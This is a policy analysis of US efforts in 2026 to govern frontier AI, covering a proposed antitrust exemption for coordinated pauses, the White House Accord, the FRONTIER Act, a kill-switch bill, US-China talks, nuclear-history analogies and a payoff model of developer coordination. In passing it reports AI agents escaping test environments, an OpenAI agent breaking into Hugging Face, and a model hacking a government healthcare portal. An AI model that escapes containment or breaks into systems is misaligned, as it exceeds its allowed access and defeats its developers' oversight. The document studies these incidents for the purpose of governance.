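On 13 July 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, tried to settle the question by statute, filing an amendment to the annual defence bill. The text published by the U.S. Congress would protect companies that exchange information or assistance in good faith to deal with a listed AI security risk. It would also protect companies that coordinate on "delaying or otherwise limiting" the development, training or release of AI, but they would first have to tell the Attorney General in writing which risk they were addressing and how far the restriction went.

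The amendment lists these risks:

- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons;
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a substantial loss of people's ability to monitor, control or shut down an AI system;
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates a reasonable risk of any of these dangers;
- theft, development or use of AI by designated foreign countries in a way that seriously threatens national security;
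- weak security that could let outsiders cause one of the first four dangers, or give those foreign countries access.

Developers could probably have used this to delay a model that was good at breaking into power grids, or one that could design its own successor without human control. A general desire to give regulators time to catch up would not have been enough.

This would have been quicker than a voluntary agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act. Companies would have needed to give notice but not wait for approval, and no official would have sat in on their meetings. But they would have carried more of the risk. A company facing a lawsuit would have had to prove that it acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial part" of the cooperation served another purpose. That could have been difficult for a developer that had saved $10 billion by pausing. The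 companies would also have lost the exemption if the Attorney General decided that they lacked good faith or were being unreasonably anticompetitive, and he could have asked a court to stop them. An administration opposed to slowing down could therefore have ended a pause soon after it began.

The public would have known little about any of this, because the government would have had to keep the notices secret. The amendment would have made a pause legal, but it provided no inspectors and no penalty for a developer that resumed work early.

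In June, Representative Bob Latta had proposed nearly the same text, adding notice to the FTC, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), introduced on 23 July, had nine sponsors from both parties and went to the Judiciary Committee. The Senate received a separate bill with the same name that day.

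The sponsors said much more about China than about pausing. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) presents the Senate bill as a defence against Chinese espionage, and its list of key provisions does not mention delay. The formal title of the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) also refers only to sharing risks. Supporters ranged from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, to the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, but none of the endorsements that Banks's office published mentions a pause. The endorsements are good evidence that sharing warnings has wide support, but only weak evidence of support for pacing.

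Banks's office also says that the bill forbids price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts. In the July amendment, those prohibitions apply only to the clause on sharing information, not to the clause on coordinated delay. The drafters may have thought that a delay would always look like one of the forbidden practices, but the omission would give critics of the exemption an obvious objection.

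The Senate ordered the amendment "to lie on the table", which is usual for an amendment awaiting a possible vote. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year, before later negotiations. By 1 December Congress had not agreed on the final defence bill, and lawmakers were pressing to add limits on chip exports to China (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The exemption was not yet law and might not be in the final text. If Congress leaves it out, the sponsors will have to start again when a new Congress meets in January 2027.

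### The White House Accord

While the exemption was stuck in Congress, the administration obtained promises directly from the companies. On 29 September Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories include two companies outside the Frontier Model Forum, Nvidia and SpaceX, but not Forum members Amazon and Microsoft.

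Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use, especially for hacking and for biological and chemical threats. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from both and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

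On 3 December the companies met administration officials to set dates. CNA (2026) reports the following commitments:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team and hire an outside auditor; announce a process for controls that stop models from accessing systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place; aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance |

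These dates are an improvement on the 2023 commitments because a company will clearly have met or missed the 1 January deadline for having an auditor. The auditor's task is less clear. The accord creates no common auditor or standard way of testing, so each company could hire a different firm to check different things. A good report on one company would then be little help in judging whether it was more careful than another. The nuclear utilities' institute, by contrast, inspects every plant against the same objectives and tells all the chief executives the results.

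The accord is voluntary and sets no penalty. A company that misses a deadline might embarrass itself and annoy the White House, which matters to companies that want government contracts and export permission, but the government would have to decide to use that influence. The accord also does not limit how fast anyone develops AI, so a developer could meet every deadline and still race its rivals.

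The signatories promised to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The accord is a voluntary promise and gives them no antitrust immunity, so as competitors they need to be careful about what they discuss.

### A standards body without a regulator

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were also planning an organisation of their own, which they hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to a report by the news site The Information relayed in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Stan's outlet had not verified the report. The body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. It could therefore supply some of the common measures that the accord lacks. The companies had not said how it would enforce its rules.

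Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American brokerage firms. The industry pays for FINRA, but most of its power comes from the law. Brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to belong to it. It can fine or expel them, and expulsion usually puts a firm out of business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties. Courts have also held that antitrust law does not apply to some conduct that the Commission supervises closely.

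A developer could apparently stay out of the planned AI body, or leave after a bad result, and still sell its models. Antitrust law would treat the companies' agreement to follow the body's rules as an ordinary agreement between competitors. Testing standards would probably be defensible, but a rule that forced a member to hold back a model that failed would raise the same antitrust problem as any other joint pause.

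In July the administration was considering a regulator on the same model, and the developers at first preferred a body with federal oversight. The plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The companies went ahead alone and quickly drew criticism. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates said that self-regulation was not enough for AI.

### The FRONTIER Act

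A bill in the House of Representatives would replace many of these promises with legal duties. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. The Office of Representative Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers, in which larger developers must also meet the duties of the smaller ones:

| Tier | Who is in it | Main added duties |
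|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years | Publish and follow a safety plan; have an independent audit every year; report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
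| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development over three years | Hire a government-licensed verifier with access to records at any time |

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable chance that a model will materially contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in one incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. A verifier that found such a danger to be imminent would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then restrict the model's development, release or internal use for 45 days under a provisional order and 90 days under a final one. Renewing the final order would require a new finding.

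Breaking the ordinary rules would cost up to $1 million per violation per day. A violation that lasted a year could cost $365 million, about 11 per cent of what the smallest "very large" developer spends on AI annually. Ignoring an emergency order could cost ten times as much, which is more than that developer's annual AI spending. These are the only substantial penalties in any of the arrangements so far.

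An emergency order avoids the antitrust problem, but it would apply to only one developer's model. Unless the Secretary also restricted similar models, the company that discovered the danger would fall behind its rivals, and developers would again have a reason not to search thoroughly for dangers. Alaga and Schuett's third step was meant to address this problem.

The emergency power would also be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Developers might welcome that limit after June, when the government used export controls to end public access to two of Anthropic's models. Under the bill, the Secretary would have to give reasons for the order and, if the developer asked for a hearing, defend it there.

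By December, Obernolte and Trahan, who wrote the bill together, disagreed about its future. It was in the Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined package might reach a vote in December. Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections. On 19 November, Trahan published a new outline that would let states keep stricter safety laws. The original bill would have barred states from adding new duties of the same kind. The outline would also require audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not accepted the changes, and Trahan was reportedly ready to proceed without him. Her revised text had not appeared by 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

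Ted Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership in January, wanted Congress to pass a different bill before then. His AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an order. He and a Republican colleague introduced it two days after OpenAI accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in. The bill covers only incidents outside structured testing and only systems that a company offers to others. The Hugging Face break-in began in a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it.

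### Talks with China

None of these measures covers Chinese developers. After a summit between Trump and President Xi Jinping, the US government announced on 25 September that the two countries would open a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Four days later, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows.

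The two governments described the talks differently. The Americans said both sides had agreed to the term "Super Intelligence". Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the term, but in its own statement, a day later, it called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". This could matter if the Americans mean to discuss only the most powerful future systems and the Chinese want to discuss AI in general, but it may be only a difference in wording.

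The incident channel, the more concrete part, is close to where RAND had suggested starting, because a government can warn another about a dangerous incident without explaining how its models work. A channel would have been useful if the systems that OpenAI's agent broke into in July had been Chinese. But a warning after an accident doesn't let either country check whether the other is slowing down, and Anthropic's conditions for a pause require that check. The governments planned to hold their next exchange by the end of November.

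## Which conditions behind the past cases AI developers share

American officials often compare AI development to the Manhattan Project. Rebecca Gibbons, who studies nuclear weapons policy, notes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026) that a congressional commission recommended a similar programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI in 2024, and that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. According to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*, the order that created Trump's Genesis Mission, a federal AI programme, also described its task as comparable to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition.

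### The case against the Manhattan Project comparison

The economic historian Adam Tooze thinks comparing AI to the Manhattan Project misrepresents who builds AI and why. In a column that the Chinese magazine Caixin published in October 2026, he writes that the Manhattan Project was a state enterprise run by experts, whereas AI grew out of the search engine and advertising businesses. Technology companies first paid for AI with their own cash and then turned to Wall Street. Tooze (2026), in *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization*, repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. Slowing AI might crash it, so investors as well as developers have a reason to oppose a pause.

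Tooze also argues that familiar history is falsely reassuring. People facing an uncertain future tend to choose stories that ended tolerably, such as the nuclear arms race, and then underestimate both the danger and how new it is. This is a fair criticism of political speeches, but other writers have drawn frightening conclusions from the same history. In *Why would anyone build it?*, the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita (2026) searched a history of the bomb for the reasons scientists kept building something they knew could destroy humanity. He found that some AI developers give very similar reasons, and he concludes that someone will almost certainly build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, if it is possible.

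The contrast between public and private work is also less sharp than it seems. Tooze himself cites an estimate that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion on the nuclear arms race between 1940 and 1996. Much of it went to private contractors, who tried to keep Washington alarmed. State control did not make the work safe either. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons* infers from nuclear accidents that regulation would do little for AI safety. But the two physicists who died at Los Alamos in 1945 and 1946 worked in a laboratory that no outside regulator could inspect, so their deaths are poor evidence against regulation.

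Gibbons accepts part of the nuclear comparison. An American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's agreement, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions. Both arrangements give one person too much responsibility. However, nuclear weapons could kill huge numbers of people within half an hour, while a model would do its damage later, through large-scale misuse. A coded lock can prevent an unauthorised launch, but it cannot prevent misuse of a model the public already has. Gibbons wants the government to have more time to prepare for such threats, and a programme "dedicated to racing" would give it less.

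### RAND's comparison of four technologies

Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND compared four technologies whose governance people had already proposed as a model for AI (*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, 2024).

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
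| Hard for newcomers to develop | Yes | Less so over time | No | No |
| Physical things to control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

He recommends different governance models for different kinds of AI. If a system is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on hardware that governments can monitor, something like the International Atomic Energy Agency might work. Under that model, other countries would get the benefits of AI without having to build their own. If the risks are minimal, governments could follow the example of the internet, where they paid for early research and then left private groups to agree on technical standards.

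Vermeer prefers genetic engineering as the example for AI that is dangerous but easy to build. In the 1970s, scientists voluntarily stopped certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and agreed on restrictions under which the work could resume.

Vermeer uses the example of encryption to warn against heavy-handed controls. The US government restricted exports of strong encryption, but determined foreign users got it anyway, and American companies lost business to foreign competitors. To satisfy the rules, some products also included deliberately weak encryption, which left security holes that lasted for decades. Vermeer fears a similar outcome if people can eventually create dangerous models on ordinary computers.

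Today's most advanced models are closest to the nuclear case because they need so much specialised hardware. But a particular ability may not always need that much, and once small companies can reproduce it cheaply, controls on large data centres will no longer contain it. A lasting arrangement would therefore have to change as the technology spreads.

### What precedents can test

Hatz, who reviewed 43 studies that draw on nuclear history, argues that a comparison can be useful even when the technologies differ. Critics often reject nuclear precedents because AI is software, has many more uses than nuclear technology and comes mainly from private companies. But if a method for inspecting uranium plants would fail for software, for example, policymakers should know that before they copy it.

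The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that a precedent can show that governments have taken a particular measure before, even if no historical episode resembles AI as a whole.

The best argument for using precedents is that they test institutions and incentives. Whether competitors make penicillin or AI models, an agreement between them is strained when one can profit by breaking it. But an arrangement that depended on a particular condition provides little evidence about cases where that condition is missing. We also cannot rerun history without the arrangement, so a single success may have resulted more from luck than from how the arrangement was designed.

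### A dominant buyer or funder

AI developers have no customer as powerful as the wartime Army. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) counted 51 notable machine learning models built by companies in 2023 and two built by governments. The count is old, but private money is still central. Anthropic filed in June 2026 to sell shares to the public, which could value it at nearly $1 trillion, according to the introduction to *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History* (Ferguson, 2026). The company had refused the Pentagon's terms a few months earlier and stayed in business. According to Mint, the government also understood the science of the bomb project, which it had started and overseen itself.

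The government could still influence developers through things they need. The War Production Board had influence over penicillin makers partly because it allocated scarce steel and tanks. AI developers need advanced chips, which come from a small number of suppliers, and permission to build data centres. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, recommends attaching basic safety and security conditions to approvals for AI infrastructure and using government purchasing to reward safer products. Trump is unlikely to do much of this while he wants faster construction. A powerful buyer who mainly wants speed could also make developers less careful.

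### A shared belief in the danger

The heads of several leading developers now say publicly that AI is dangerous enough to justify slowing down. The administration has treated their warnings as a commercial ploy. Vice President JD Vance called the companies' requests for regulation a Trojan horse, and Tooze notes that some suspect them of spreading fear to protect a fragile monopoly.

Recent accidents may not settle the disagreement. A *Foreign Affairs* article that Minval Politika published in Russian notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all reported models escaping test environments and reaching the internet without permission. But according to the article, these events probably won't create the kind of lasting political pressure that the bombing of Hiroshima did, because they are remote from most people's lives and have not caused large-scale damage.

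AI developers may not need to agree on everything to coordinate on safety. Vermeer attributes the success at Asilomar partly to its narrow subject, a set of technical hazards that a small group of scientists could discuss. Later arguments about editing human embryos involved ethics, more money and many more people, and produced no similar consensus. AI developers could probably agree that a model should not escape its test environment, even if they disagree about whether superintelligence would kill everyone.

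Even a sincere belief in the danger may not change what companies do. Vermeer points out that many people who wrote or signed the 2023 pause letter ignored it themselves. This condition is therefore partly met, but only among developers and mostly in what they say.

### Work that outsiders can inspect

Software leaves fewer traces than uranium, but training an advanced model requires many chips. Hatz cites work by Mauricio Baker, who thinks verification could be about as manageable as in past nuclear agreements if inspectors concentrated on hardware. Other researchers in her review are more cautious, because chips are not radioactive and so are easier to hide, and because a trained model that leaks can spread beyond the reach of hardware controls.

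How much inspectors can learn depends on what developers have promised. Under the Acheson-Lilienthal plan of 1946, finding a forbidden uranium mine would have proved a violation. A large training run during an agreed pause might be similarly obvious to someone monitoring the chips. But monitoring the chips would reveal little about whether a developer had tested its model properly.

Checking the tests requires access to the company, which Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to independent evaluators. Access may not be enough, because a developer can miss problems in its own systems. Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in before OpenAI accepted responsibility for it. Evaluators who read only a company's own reports would probably learn of such an incident even later.

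### Safety knowledge that reveals few secrets

Some safety knowledge is easy to separate from commercial secrets. Anthropic could tell its rivals how a test had accidentally remained connected to the internet without explaining how it trains its models. Developers could also agree on a common test of hacking ability while keeping their training methods private.

The separation is harder when the warning concerns what a new model can do. A developer that warns its rivals that its unreleased model can find weaknesses in power grids also reveals how far ahead it is. The nuclear utilities' institute can hide one plant's mistake among dozens of sites, but Ferguson counts only about five American companies in the AI race, so removing the developer's name from a warning would hide much less.

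The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* proposes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclose their plans in confidence and develop shared safety protocols. The protocols are the easier of the two, because companies can agree on them without revealing their plans. Secrecy may also protect a developer's lead less than the developer hopes. Hatz cites Toby Ord's argument that important AI ideas would leak, as ideas did from the Manhattan Project, leaving rival teams close behind and little time for safety work at the end. A developer that withheld a safety method might therefore gain only a brief advantage.

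### A credible penalty

No existing agreement between AI developers has a penalty large enough to deter a company that expects to profit by breaking it. The White House Accord sets no penalty, and the FRONTIER Act's fines are not yet law. The export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed that the government can act quickly, but a penalty works best when companies know in advance how to avoid it.

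CNAS suggests using liability and insurance to give developers commercial reasons to be safe. Similarly, the nuclear utilities' insurer charges less for plants with good inspection grades. AI insurers would first need test results they could compare across companies, and the planned standards body might provide them.

National-security pressure makes penalties politically harder to impose. The AI Now Institute argues that talk of an arms race makes any restraint on companies seem unpatriotic. A regulator that delayed an important model could expect accusations of helping China.

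### When information is enough

Developers need only information about each other to coordinate if each would be worse off skipping a safety measure alone than adopting it together. This is the version of the earlier example in which joint testing has a payoff of 3 and skipping alone has a payoff of 2. Securing a test environment is probably such a case, because it costs little compared with developing a model and an escaped agent causes trouble for its own developer. A company that hears about a rival's accident therefore has good reason to check its own systems.

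Holding back a finished model is different because a rival can take customers by releasing first. This resembles the version in which a developer that skips alone gets 4. Even perfect information about the rival would not remove the temptation to skip, so the agreement needs a penalty. If inspectors catch one violation in four, the penalty must exceed 4 to outweigh the extra 1 that a developer gains by skipping.

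Other pressures can reduce the penalty required. Suppose wary customers and higher insurance costs cut the payoff from skipping alone to 3.5. A developer that expects its rival to test would then gain only 0.5 by skipping, so a penalty just above 2 would deter it at the same detection rate. If the payoff fell below 3, information alone could be enough.

### Does a foreign rival make domestic agreement pointless?

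Trump's main argument against slowing down is that China would catch up or take the lead. A foreign rival makes the agreement harder to enforce, but not impossible. If a foreign developer in the example takes 2.5 from each American developer that stops to test, an American developer that skips testing gains 1 and avoids losing 2.5. The original penalty of 2 is then too small, but a penalty above 3.5 would still work if inspectors caught every violation.

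Whether the country should enforce it is a separate question. If both American developers test, each now gets 0.5, for a total of 1. If both skip, their total is 2, which supports the objection only if no one else is affected. If each skipped test also does an average of 2 in harm to other Americans, through break-ins or failed services, the total when both skip falls to −2. Testing is then better for the country, even though each developer would prefer to skip. Losing ground to China could also hurt people outside the companies, so a government would have to estimate both kinds of harm.

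The accidents of 2026 suggest that the harm at home is real. OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face, which is based in New York, and in September news emerged that an OpenAI model had hacked into the healthcare portal of Australia, an American ally. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) makes a similar argument about military AI, warning that relaxing safety standards for models used in defence would damage American security itself. An army gains little by adopting a system before its enemy does if the system fails when soldiers rely on it.

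The size of the foreign threat is also uncertain. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* argues that neither America nor China can achieve true dominance. If so, a few weeks' delay would matter less than in a race with one winner. Companies have sometimes had an interest in portraying AI as such a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that a 2021 commission full of industry insiders, chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned about China and called for a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI. In 2025 Schmidt and two co-authors warned that a country openly seeking a monopoly on superintelligence would invite sabotage, including attacks on its data centres.

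These replies support a test that takes weeks much better than an open-ended pause, which could last long enough to use up the American lead. A domestic agreement also cannot protect Americans from an accident in a Chinese laboratory. That protection would require the two governments to cooperate. MIRI points out that China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan, but the Japanese army was a threat both sides could see. According to Homeland Security Newswire, China has read the recent calls for a slowdown as an attempt to preserve America's lead.
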